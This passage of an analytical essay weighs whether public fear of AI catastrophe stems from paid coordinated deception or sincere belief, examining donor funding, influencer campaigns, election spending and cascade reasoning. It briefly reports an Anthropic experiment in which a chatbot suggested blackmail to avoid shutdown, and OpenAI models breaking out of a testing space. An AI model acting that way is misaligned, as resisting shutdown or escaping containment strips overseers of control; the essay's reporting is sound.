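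These donors may also have something to gain. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) reports that people at the AI companies have pledged to donate shares that could be worth well over $100 billion once the companies are listed. That money could make the donor network far more powerful, but it can't explain the fear, which spread before anyone could spend the money.

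### Where the $1 billion comes from

Weiss-Blatt published her first total at the end of 2023, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. Using the organisations' own websites and public lists of grants, she calculated that since 2014 effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from three smaller funds, including one that belonged to FTX. She left out grants for work on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation.

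A second summary reached $883 million, still short of a billion. Neither summary included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Weiss-Blatt added that money in a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, raising the two totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

Much of FLI's money came from one gift. In 2021 Buterin gave it a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency traded by so few people that he expected FLI to raise $10–25 million by selling it. FLI raised nearly $500 million. Buterin has since criticised the institute for moving from technical work into political campaigning, according to *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*. So a large part of the money in the alleged $1 billion plot came from a gift that raised far more than the donor expected, and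 he now dislikes some of what it pays for.

The figure is a reasonable rough estimate of what rich donors have made available for reducing the risk of AI catastrophe. But it is a bad estimate of spending to frighten the public, because it includes grants for laboratory research as well as for films. Open Philanthropy, for example, has funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The total covers about a decade, so it averages $110–150 million a year. By comparison, Leading the Future, which was new in November 2025, said in April 2026 that it had already received $140 million in contributions and commitments.

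Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate. Shared funding still justifies looking for coordination, since groups that depend on one foundation have reason to stay on good terms with it. But an accuser would need grant conditions, common drafts or messages between the groups to show that they agreed on what to tell the public.

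### What the money can explain

Funding can largely explain why people hear a message. ControlAI, a British group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. Funding also explains the volume of material, because people who might have written an occasional blog post can work on the subject full time. It can explain timing too, because a funder can pay for advertisements in five states in the same week.

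It does much less to explain Sacks's polls. If donors had taught Americans to fear AI, we would expect Americans to share the donors' fear of existential risk. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Sacks's explanation also fits the timing poorly. The Inquirer reports that for a decade donors had mostly paid for efforts to persuade elite institutions, and that recruiting video creators was a recent change of strategy. When Sacks blamed donors for public opinion, they had only just begun to address the public on a large scale.

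The money probably had some effect. Years of grants produced experts whom journalists could quote, and Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about extinction slightly raise worry about it. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides the budgets of AI safety groups, so a gap between their polls doesn't measure the money's effect.

Some investors have a similar theory that China pays Americans to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that it has spread among the Silicon Valley elite despite a lack of evidence. Gavin Baker, the investor who had also blamed Anthropic's Dario Amodei for local opposition, was one of the people who suggested it. Anyone who believes either theory can avoid asking whether people near a planned data centre simply don't want one.

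Funding also doesn't show by itself that the people who receive it are lying. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, made a paid episode with ControlAI for his channel SciShow. He told the Post that he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the payment bought ControlAI access to his audience but not his agreement. Other recipients may have held their beliefs before they got a grant, since a foundation that worries about AI naturally looks for people who share the worry. A list of grants could look the same whether the funder chose people who already believed in the risk or paid people to pretend they did.

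Weiss-Blatt's own research contains some of the best evidence that leading effective altruists were sincere. *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, her article in Techdirt, argues that they attracted recruits with charity for the world's poor and then steered them towards AI. It quotes an influential member who in 2011 advised a careers group to talk in public about "lives saved" and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that putting AI into the movement's public image was "just shooting yourself in the foot". The blogger Scott Alexander, who now disputes the idea of a corporate plot, agreed that effective altruists should be "kind of quiet" about AI.

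People who gave money for malaria nets have reason to be annoyed by this. Some members objected too. Jan Kulveit wrote in 2018 that, with some exaggeration, the arrangement felt like a conspiracy or a church, and a 2019 guide told members to mention several causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. But the people responsible were hiding how much they worried about AI, at a time when the worry embarrassed them. Someone who had invented the danger to raise money would have had no reason to hide it.

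### Five marks of astroturfing

The definition of coordinated deception given earlier requires an agreement and either disbelief or concealment. Paid campaigns rarely leave evidence of what their organisers believe, but they often leave evidence of what they concealed. An investigator can look for five things:

- a hidden sponsor, so that the audience cannot tell who is behind a message
- a supplied script, which the speaker passes off as a personal opinion
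- payment for the speaker
- a false identity, such as an actor who pretends to be a local worker
- timing that no shared event explains, as when many strangers make the same unusual argument on a day without news

Hiding a sponsor or using a false identity is deceptive in itself. Payment, scripts and planned timing are normal in advertising and are deceptive only when somebody hides them. Counting how many of these features a campaign has would therefore be a mistake, because a campaign with three harmless ones may be more honest than a campaign with one serious one.

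*An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) describes a clear case unrelated to AI. A TikTok user called Drew complained about grocery prices near Dallas. He was really Alex Forrester, a Utah man who later admitted he didn't live in Texas, and a progressive group was paying its creators up to $30 per post. Similar campaigns paid ordinary people to promote a Los Angeles mayoral candidate, oppose a bill that the cryptocurrency industry wanted, and demand tighter regulation of AI.

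Undisclosed paid posts are easy to arrange. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) found that 35% of the TikTok influencers approached in a sting before the November 2026 elections agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. An undisclosed paid post about AI may therefore be better evidence of how the influencer trade works than of how either side of the AI debate behaves.

### Paid creators on both sides

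On 9 February 2026, FLI announced its largest advertising campaign under its own name (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The campaign, Protect What's Human, could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its advertisements praise the working hands that built America and do not mention extinction. The announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

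The campaign also recruited people to make its videos. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", 2026) describes a recruitment page run by the public relations firm People First. The firm sought builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, regardless of how many followers they had, and its page repeated the words "hard work", "family", "faith" and "freedom". Creators followed a common framework and received payment 10 to 15 working days after finishing.

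This campaign involves payment and something close to a script. The campaign as a whole has no hidden sponsor, because FLI announced it publicly. But a viewer who sees a teacher talking about AI on TikTok probably has not read the announcement, so each video needs its own disclosure. A real teacher has not adopted a false identity, even if the firm chose her because she looked like an ordinary American. The campaign's subject matter is a better ground for complaint. FLI exists mainly to prevent extreme, large-scale risks, but its advertisements are about work and children, which are more popular concerns. This resembles what Weiss-Blatt found in the early effective altruist forums.

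Other safety groups recruit just as openly. FLI has paid for 30 media projects since 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley spent eight weeks supporting about a dozen creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as catastrophe. In June the Center for AI Safety advertised for a social media manager to "build the amplifier network", according to Huxiu. At the Berkeley event the YouTuber Drew Spartz described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said the video had failed until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then got 10 million views. Spartz took the word from a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, but he clearly chose it to frighten people.

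The most troubling case on this side comes from Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube audience. On 5 September 2026, three days before Coxon's resignation, she published a video about an offer to tell her viewers that AI will kill everyone. According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm offered her a high fee and would not name its client. The script was already finished, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera. She refused. If she had accepted, her viewers would have mistaken someone else's words for an independent scientist's judgement.

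Hossenfelder's story is good evidence that at least one client wanted to secretly pay creators to spread fear of AI. The client is unidentified, so the story isn't evidence against any particular donor, and it doesn't show how many other creators accepted. She also said that people pay for the opposite message, and that most deals of both kinds stay private.

Reporters have documented paid campaigns for the opposite message in more detail. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* describes Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future that does not have to name its donors. In April 2026 the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told 1.4 million Instagram followers that America needed to invest in its own AI. She labelled the post as an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. A marketing agency then offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese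 AI as a threat. WIRED learned of the offer because the agency approached the article's writer, and several other creators confirmed the details.

The sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US" and went on to worry about Chinese access to data on "me and my kids". An influencer who read it out would be presenting the message as a personal discovery, and perhaps claiming to have children, on behalf of a sponsor the audience had never heard of. Leading the Future's spokesman defended the campaign as a way to reach the broadest possible audience and accused "dark money doomer groups" of spreading misinformation. The group was therefore paying to spread fear of China while accusing its opponents of paying to spread fear of AI.

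A larger case followed in November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid over more than a year to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, though one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Others had links to Innovation Council Action, another political group that does not have to name its donors. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) repeated the findings as allegations, which seems right because Model Republic inferred most of the payments.

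On this evidence, undisclosed sponsorship is better documented among opponents of AI regulation than among its supporters. That may be partly because Model Republic has little reason to investigate its allies, since it belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies. This concern does not apply to WIRED's report.

Humans First is harder to classify. If The Dossier is right about the founders' jobs, the group's website did not tell visitors that professional AI safety advocates had set it up. That makes them a hidden sponsor in all but the narrowest sense. The group's early Instagram account also consisted almost entirely of staff from effective altruist organisations. But The Dossier offers no document to support its further claim that the real aim is censorship. It also accepts that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who signed a related declaration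 on AI, may hold their views sincerely. It says the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them," which implies that the fear already existed.

FLI produced that declaration after a meeting of about 90 political and community leaders at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The meeting was so secret that the guests did not know who else was coming, according to The Verge's report, *Pro human ai declaration fli* (2026). FLI published the declaration in March under its own name, with the signatories listed. It is ordinary politics to negotiate in secret and then publish a signed text, as unions and governments often do.

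### Grants that pay for journalists

The New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (May 2026) claimed that effective altruism had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms, and called the movement progressive and cult-like. The best-documented part of the charge concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at news organisations and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News among the hosts. Tarbell's money comes from Open Philanthropy, FLI and two other funds with ties to effective altruism.

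The programme's reporters are paid, but they work under their own names, and a reader who looks up the programme can find out who funds it. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, which calls the programme a fear factory, traces a significant part of the money to Moskovitz's foundation.

Money can influence coverage even when the donors are known. A funder that pays for reporters to cover AI gets more stories about AI than editors would otherwise have commissioned. It can also choose applicants who already find the subject alarming, and a reporter who hopes for another grant may avoid annoying the people who award it. This influence is hard to measure because nobody has to dictate a story. An instruction to write or drop a particular article would prove the stronger charge, as would evidence that a fellow lost a place for writing something reassuring.

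Newsrooms also take money from the companies they cover. In its report on the safety movement's influencers, the Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose president helps fund Leading the Future. A reader who distrusts Tarbell's fellows because of who pays them should be equally wary of that partnership.

### The backlash on X

After Coxon's resignation, critics of AI safety accused its supporters of running a paid influence campaign. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project made the same accusation against the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the model-testing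 group METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

All of these arguments existed before September, but each spiked immediately after Coxon's thread. Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and a few commentators on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

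The study shows that people with a financial or political interest were prominent in the backlash, but it is much weaker evidence that they organised it. Johnston searched for phrases used by people who attack AI safety, then looked at who was using them. That method finds the loudest accounts, but it can't reveal what share of all criticism came from them, or how many unconnected people expressed the same opinion in different words. Deciding which accounts count as connected also takes judgement, and Johnston campaigns for one side. He does acknowledge that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too.

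The spike is ambiguous because, by the time Johnston wrote, Coxon's thread had 173 million views and Amodei's essay had proposed METR as an inspector of AI companies. People who disliked either one had a reason to complain that week, and people who had just heard of METR wanted to know what it was. The fifth mark of astroturfing is timing that no shared event explains, but the thread and the essay could explain this spike.

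The same standard applies to Coxon. Elon Musk wrote that the thread's success "seems like a setup" and called it a psychological operation, three days before he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Huxiu, Coxon later told CNN that he had polished the text with friends in a shared document and had arranged for people to help with the first reposts. This small-scale coordination helps explain how a new account found its first readers, but it does not explain 173 million views or give any reason to think that he disbelieved what he wrote.

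Better evidence against the critics would be drafts that circulated before they posted, identical unusual wording from people who don't know each other, or records of payment. Many of the accounts Johnston names belong to people who openly work for investors or political groups, so even proof that they had coordinated would not show that they had a hidden sponsor. Model Republic's November investigation went further because it looked for payments to people who appeared independent.

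### Election money

Campaign finance is easier to trace because American super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) uses those filings to count $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November 2026. Groups that want more rules for AI spent $44.4 million of that, and groups on what she calls the tech right, which want few rules, spent $27.9 million. Reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on 3 December and could change the totals.

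| Side | Main groups | Known sources of money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right ($27.9 million) | Leading the Future and its affiliates | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Lost the three competitive general-election races it chose |
| AI safety (part of the $44.4 million) | Public First and its affiliates | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
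| AI populists (the rest of the $44.4 million) | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | For Guardrails Alliance, AI workers and two unions of teachers and professors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The donations exceed the spending because groups can save money for later elections, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* puts Amodei's gift at $1 million.

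The side that wants regulation spent more on these races than the side that accuses it of buying public opinion. But not all of the $44.4 million went to warnings of extinction. The populist groups object to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself, and they attack candidates for taking the industry's money. The largest known gift on the safety side came from an AI company, not from the effective altruist foundations in Sacks's account. Executives and investors in the same industry funded both sides, which is hard to reconcile with a single plan to frighten the public.

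Neither side made its purpose obvious to voters, and both worked through groups whose names don't mention AI. Leading the Future used "Think Big" to support Democrats and "American Mission" to support Republicans, while Public First used "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values." Voters could find the main donors in public records, but few of them check.

The filings cover only spending for or against candidates, so they leave out issue campaigns, such as FLI's, and payments to influencers who praise American AI without mentioning an election. Their totals can also differ from those in the press. In the South Carolina Senate race, Leading the Future's network reported spending $3.2 million in support of Darline Graham, while press reports put the sum at $4.8 million.

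Graham lost. Gage credits the two populist groups with eleven victories out of eleven, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they defeated ten people. Most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 Republican House seats, so many would probably have lost anyway. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

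## The view that the concern is sincere, whether right or wrong

Campaign filings and leaked scripts can expose a hidden sponsor, but they rarely show whether the people who warn about AI believe what they say. Many commentators accept that the concern is sincere, including some who find the warnings absurd. Some think the warnings are right, some think they are honest mistakes, and some think a few opportunists are using a sincere majority.

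### Who thinks the worried mean it

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people who worry about AI existential risk are both sincere and right. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published his argument that the threat is real. A day later it ran an opposing essay, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), which argued that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors.

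Scott Alexander agrees with Soares that the danger is real. He helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In an October 2026 essay, he argues against the idea of a corporate plot by examining whether experts outside the companies share the concern, whether the executives voiced it before they had companies, and whether such a plot would make business sense. He could be right on all three points even if AI were harmless, because they mainly concern whether people mean their warnings.

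People who take the danger seriously disagree widely about its size. Evan Hubinger's estimate was over 10% within ten years. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and worked on *AI 2027*, says about 80%. The organisers of a planned campaign would have little reason to create such differences, though the differences don't rule one out.

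The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who worry about existential risk from AI are sincere but mistaken. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate, and Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called Alexander's integrity "inspiring" but most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make paperclips that uses human bodies as raw material. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) still called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He had earlier accused Pinker of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventional lives.

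Honest people can disagree about whether a machine needs a desire for power to be dangerous, which is the question behind this quarrel. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and that the urge to dominate is a separate trait that evolved in some animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2012 that a highly capable system doesn't need such an urge, because whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.

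The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the catastrophe scenarios without calling them a fraud. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes their dispute with *AI 2027* as a clash of worldviews with little middle ground, and adds that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. If that's true, we should expect each side to suspect the other of bad faith, because a conclusion can look like a pretence to people who don't share the assumptions that make it seem obvious.

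Others accept that the concern is sincere but leave open whether the risk is real. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, presumes that safety researchers believe their warnings and wonders why they deliver them so badly. Hubinger mentioned human extinction like "a fun little factoid". Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, gave a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or unable to live normally, and put that estimate in a long post full of qualifications. A professional publicist would probably have presented the warnings better, though real campaigns can also be clumsy.

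A mixed view is also common. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk may have selfish reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A well-known theory in economics explains how sincere and selfish people can end up supporting the same cause.

### Baptists and bootleggers

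In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He expected businesses to be grateful for attempts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays.

Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought it was wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and paid no tax on it, supported the bans because their legal competitors had to close for a day. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban passed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for one, and the bootleggers could then give the politicians some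 of the money they expected to make. Yandle adds in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the Baptists also watched for violations after the law passed, which protected the bootleggers' Sunday trade for free.

The two groups never have to meet, and they can despise each other. They differ over the details of a rule, because bootleggers want to stop legal sales on Sunday but not drinking itself. Yandle therefore looks for selfish interests in a law's details more than in its stated purpose.

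One of his examples is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres and paid biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81% to $86.6 million. The company would have made the same profit whether or not the owl needed the forest.

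Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, applied the Baptists and bootleggers theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. As SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised it, his Baptists spread the moral panic and his bootleggers take advantage of it. Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks were now much larger.

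Andreessen conceded that Baptists can be sincere, and even right, while still giving bootleggers cover. He also wrote that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. His answer was that AI is mathematics and code, so it isn't alive and can't want to kill anyone. If Bostrom's argument is correct, both this objection and Pinker's fail.

If Yandle's theory is right, a good cause can produce a bad law, so voters should check who gains from the details. But bootleggers would support Sunday closing whether or not drinking harmed families, so their support doesn't show whether the Baptists are right about alcohol.

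Andreessen stretched Yandle's theory when he wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger". In the theory, bootleggers profit from the restriction itself. A researcher funded by grants may gain from public worry, but could lose the job if strict rules solved the problem. Andreessen's test would also make every doctor paid to study the harm from smoking a bootlegger. Elsewhere in the essay, he called the AI risk movement a cult whose members had worked themselves into a frenzy, which implies that most of them believe what they say.

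In a later essay, a16z describes advocacy groups as idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share. The opponents of regulation include the same two types. Some sincerely believe that open competition makes technology safer, and some are investors who earn more without rules. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, and he is a major donor to Leading the Future.

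Amodei's proposal to limit the pace of AI development is harder to judge. A limit could protect whichever company is ahead, which according to David Karpf was Anthropic. But a person who sincerely feared superintelligence would want the same limit. Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge if it fell behind and still supported a limit, or if it accepted one that restricted the leading company most. Even if a company supported the wider movement for purely selfish reasons, that alone would not make the movement a coordinated deception.

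### How honest people can spread a false alarm

If the people who worry about AI risk are sincere but mistaken, we need to explain how so many intelligent people made the same mistake. Part of the answer could be an information cascade, a process the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described in 1992. In a cascade, people sensibly follow those who spoke before them, and so stop adding evidence of their own.

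Suppose AI is safe, and researchers who start with no opinion study the question one after another. Each study has a two-in-three chance of being right. Each researcher hears the earlier researchers' conclusions but not their reasons, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own study.

1. The first researcher's study happens to point to danger, and she says so.
2. The second researcher's study also points to danger, and he says so.
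3. The third researcher's study points to safety. But she has heard two conclusions for danger and has only one for safety, so she reasonably sides with danger.
4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have said "danger" whatever her study showed. He still has two studies against his one, so he says "danger" too, as does everyone after him.

A hundred researchers could agree in this way on the strength of two unlucky studies. The chance that the first two are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, while the chance that both are right is 4/9. If they disagree, their conclusions cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The group therefore ends up agreeing on the wrong answer with probability

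(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

If 101 researchers voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

A cascade can just as easily produce false calm about something dangerous. It also depends on people hearing conclusions without reasons, whereas researchers who fear AI have published their reasons for decades. So a cascade better explains why a busy politician or a celebrity signs a statement than why a specialist does.

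Specialists may agree partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to become specialists. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computing graduates believe AI could end in catastrophe. Half of these believers apply for jobs in AI safety, but only one in thirty of the other 900 do. Believers then make up 50 of the 80 applicants, or more than 60%, compared with 10% of all the graduates, though nobody has lied or changed their mind. A foundation that gives its grants to the keenest applicants would raise the share of believers further.

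*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those who worried least also knew the fewest AI safety concepts. This result is hard to interpret because learning about the subject may make people worry more, but people who already worry also have more reason to study it.

Close social ties can strengthen the agreement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to reason alike. In such a group, a member who hears an argument from five friends may count it as five independent opinions when all five got it from the same blog post. *Epistemic Norms*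 therefore recommends that researchers share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

Critics of AI also have their own circle. When Wennerberg asked at a talk by Paris Marx why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres seem so disconnected, the audience laughed.

News and social media then pass on the most frightening claims. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that scary stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators have learned to use this to get attention. The YouTuber whose video became popular once its title mentioned murder learned this too. A reporter who interviews ten researchers and quotes only the most alarmed can mislead readers without misquoting anybody.

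Lewis also points to earlier panics, such as a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) similarly finds that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", though it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately. A long record of false alarms is a good reason to start out sceptical. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record either has failed or is still pending.

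Some disasters also fail to happen because people work to prevent them. Lewis himself accepts that nuclear war was a real existential risk and that dismantling weapons has reduced it. The sceptic Michael Shermer took comfort from the safety work already under way. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a similar reply to him, that people were doing that work because they took the risk seriously.

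One prediction that Lewis treats as a false alarm was nearly accurate. He mocks a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, because Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

Critics also offer psychological explanations for the fear. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps how people reason about AI risk, records two speakers who traced the fear to fiction and culture, one who blamed male anxiety about status, and one who compared the fear to a religious error. But six speakers on the worried side blamed complacency and denial for delays in making AI safe. Each side can explain why the other would believe something false, so these explanations don't help much in deciding who is right.

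### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for mistakes in the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of scholarly journals for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit, and kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

The reviewers concluded that much of the field rests on assumptions it rarely examines. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans and took its success at games and benchmarks as proof of general ability. A considerable share assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware without explaining how. Papers also very often calculated probabilities for events nobody has seen, which the reviewers thought made guesses look precise. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost no papers discussed the chips, money,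 companies and politics that AI depends on. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that runaway growth in machine intelligence is unlikely because hardware is improving more slowly and each new advance takes more research.

These are mostly criticisms of people's reasoning, and all of them could apply to sincere researchers. The review sometimes comes close to alleging dishonesty, for example when it says that powerful companies hype human-level AI to raise their value, but it doesn't test whether anyone believes the hype. It also lists Andreessen among the people who helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of US policy, although he has spent years fighting that agenda.

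Leonard Dung, one of the philosophers criticised in the review, has a good reply to the point about consciousness. In one of his papers, he describes a dangerous system by what it can do, such as plan, persuade, hack and conduct research, none of which requires consciousness. When OpenAI's models broke out of their testing space in July 2026, people could see this without deciding whether the models were conscious.

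It is fairer to criticize the 81 papers for neglecting chips, money and politics, but that criticism doesn't apply to everyone who worries about AI. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases don't cover every scientific view and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. *AI 2027*, which appeared about six months after their search, came with detailed forecasts of computing power. Thorstad's argument is also weaker now, because AI speeds up the research that produces its successors.

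### What each view predicts

People who are sincere should be as worried in private as they are in public, whether or not they are right. Private statements can therefore expose a deception, but they can't show that the danger is real. We need evidence about AI itself and about how the belief spread to tell whether sincere people are right.

| View | What it predicts | Why a deception would not predict it |
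|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | People who warn are at least as worried in private. Outsiders who test AI systems also find dangerous behaviour, and it becomes more serious as the systems become more capable. | Deceivers would be calmer in private, and independent tests would have no reason to confirm a danger they had invented. |
| Sincere and mistaken | People who warn are worried in private, but the worry is concentrated among those who know one another or read the same work. When their forecasts fail, some admit it and change their minds. | Deceivers would not need to persuade themselves or their friends. They would drop the message when it stopped paying, not when a forecast failed. |
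| Mostly sincere, with opportunists | Campaigners and companies support the same rule in general but quarrel over its details. Campaigners keep supporting rules that hurt the companies. | If the campaigners were part of a company plot, they would accept the details that suited the companies. |

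## What a speaker's motive tells you about the truth of a claim

People who reject warnings about AI often begin with what the speaker stands to gain. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and many safety researchers live on grants from donors who fear AI. A motive argument is an argument that a claim is false or doubtful because of what its speaker stands to gain. With every step written out, it goes like this:

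1. The speaker gains if people believe the claim.
2. People who gain from a claim would make it whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that the speaker makes the claim is no evidence for it.
4. So the claim is false.

The premise that a speaker benefits from a claim can be wrong. Some investors, for example, thought Amodei's warnings were bad for business. The premise that a speaker who benefits would make the claim whether or not it was true is usually an exaggeration. A mechanic earns money by finding faults in cars, but most mechanics still find more faults in bad cars than in good ones, so their reports are some evidence of a car's condition.

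Suppose, though, that both premises are completely true of Amodei. He would then be certain to warn us whether or not the danger were real. We can measure the strength of his warning as evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that he would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that he would give it if it weren't. Here the ratio is 1, so his warning isn't evidence either way. If a listener's other evidence supported a 10% chance of catastrophe and the warning had raised their estimate to 15%, learning about the motive should bring it back to 10%, but no lower, because the other evidence hasn't changed.

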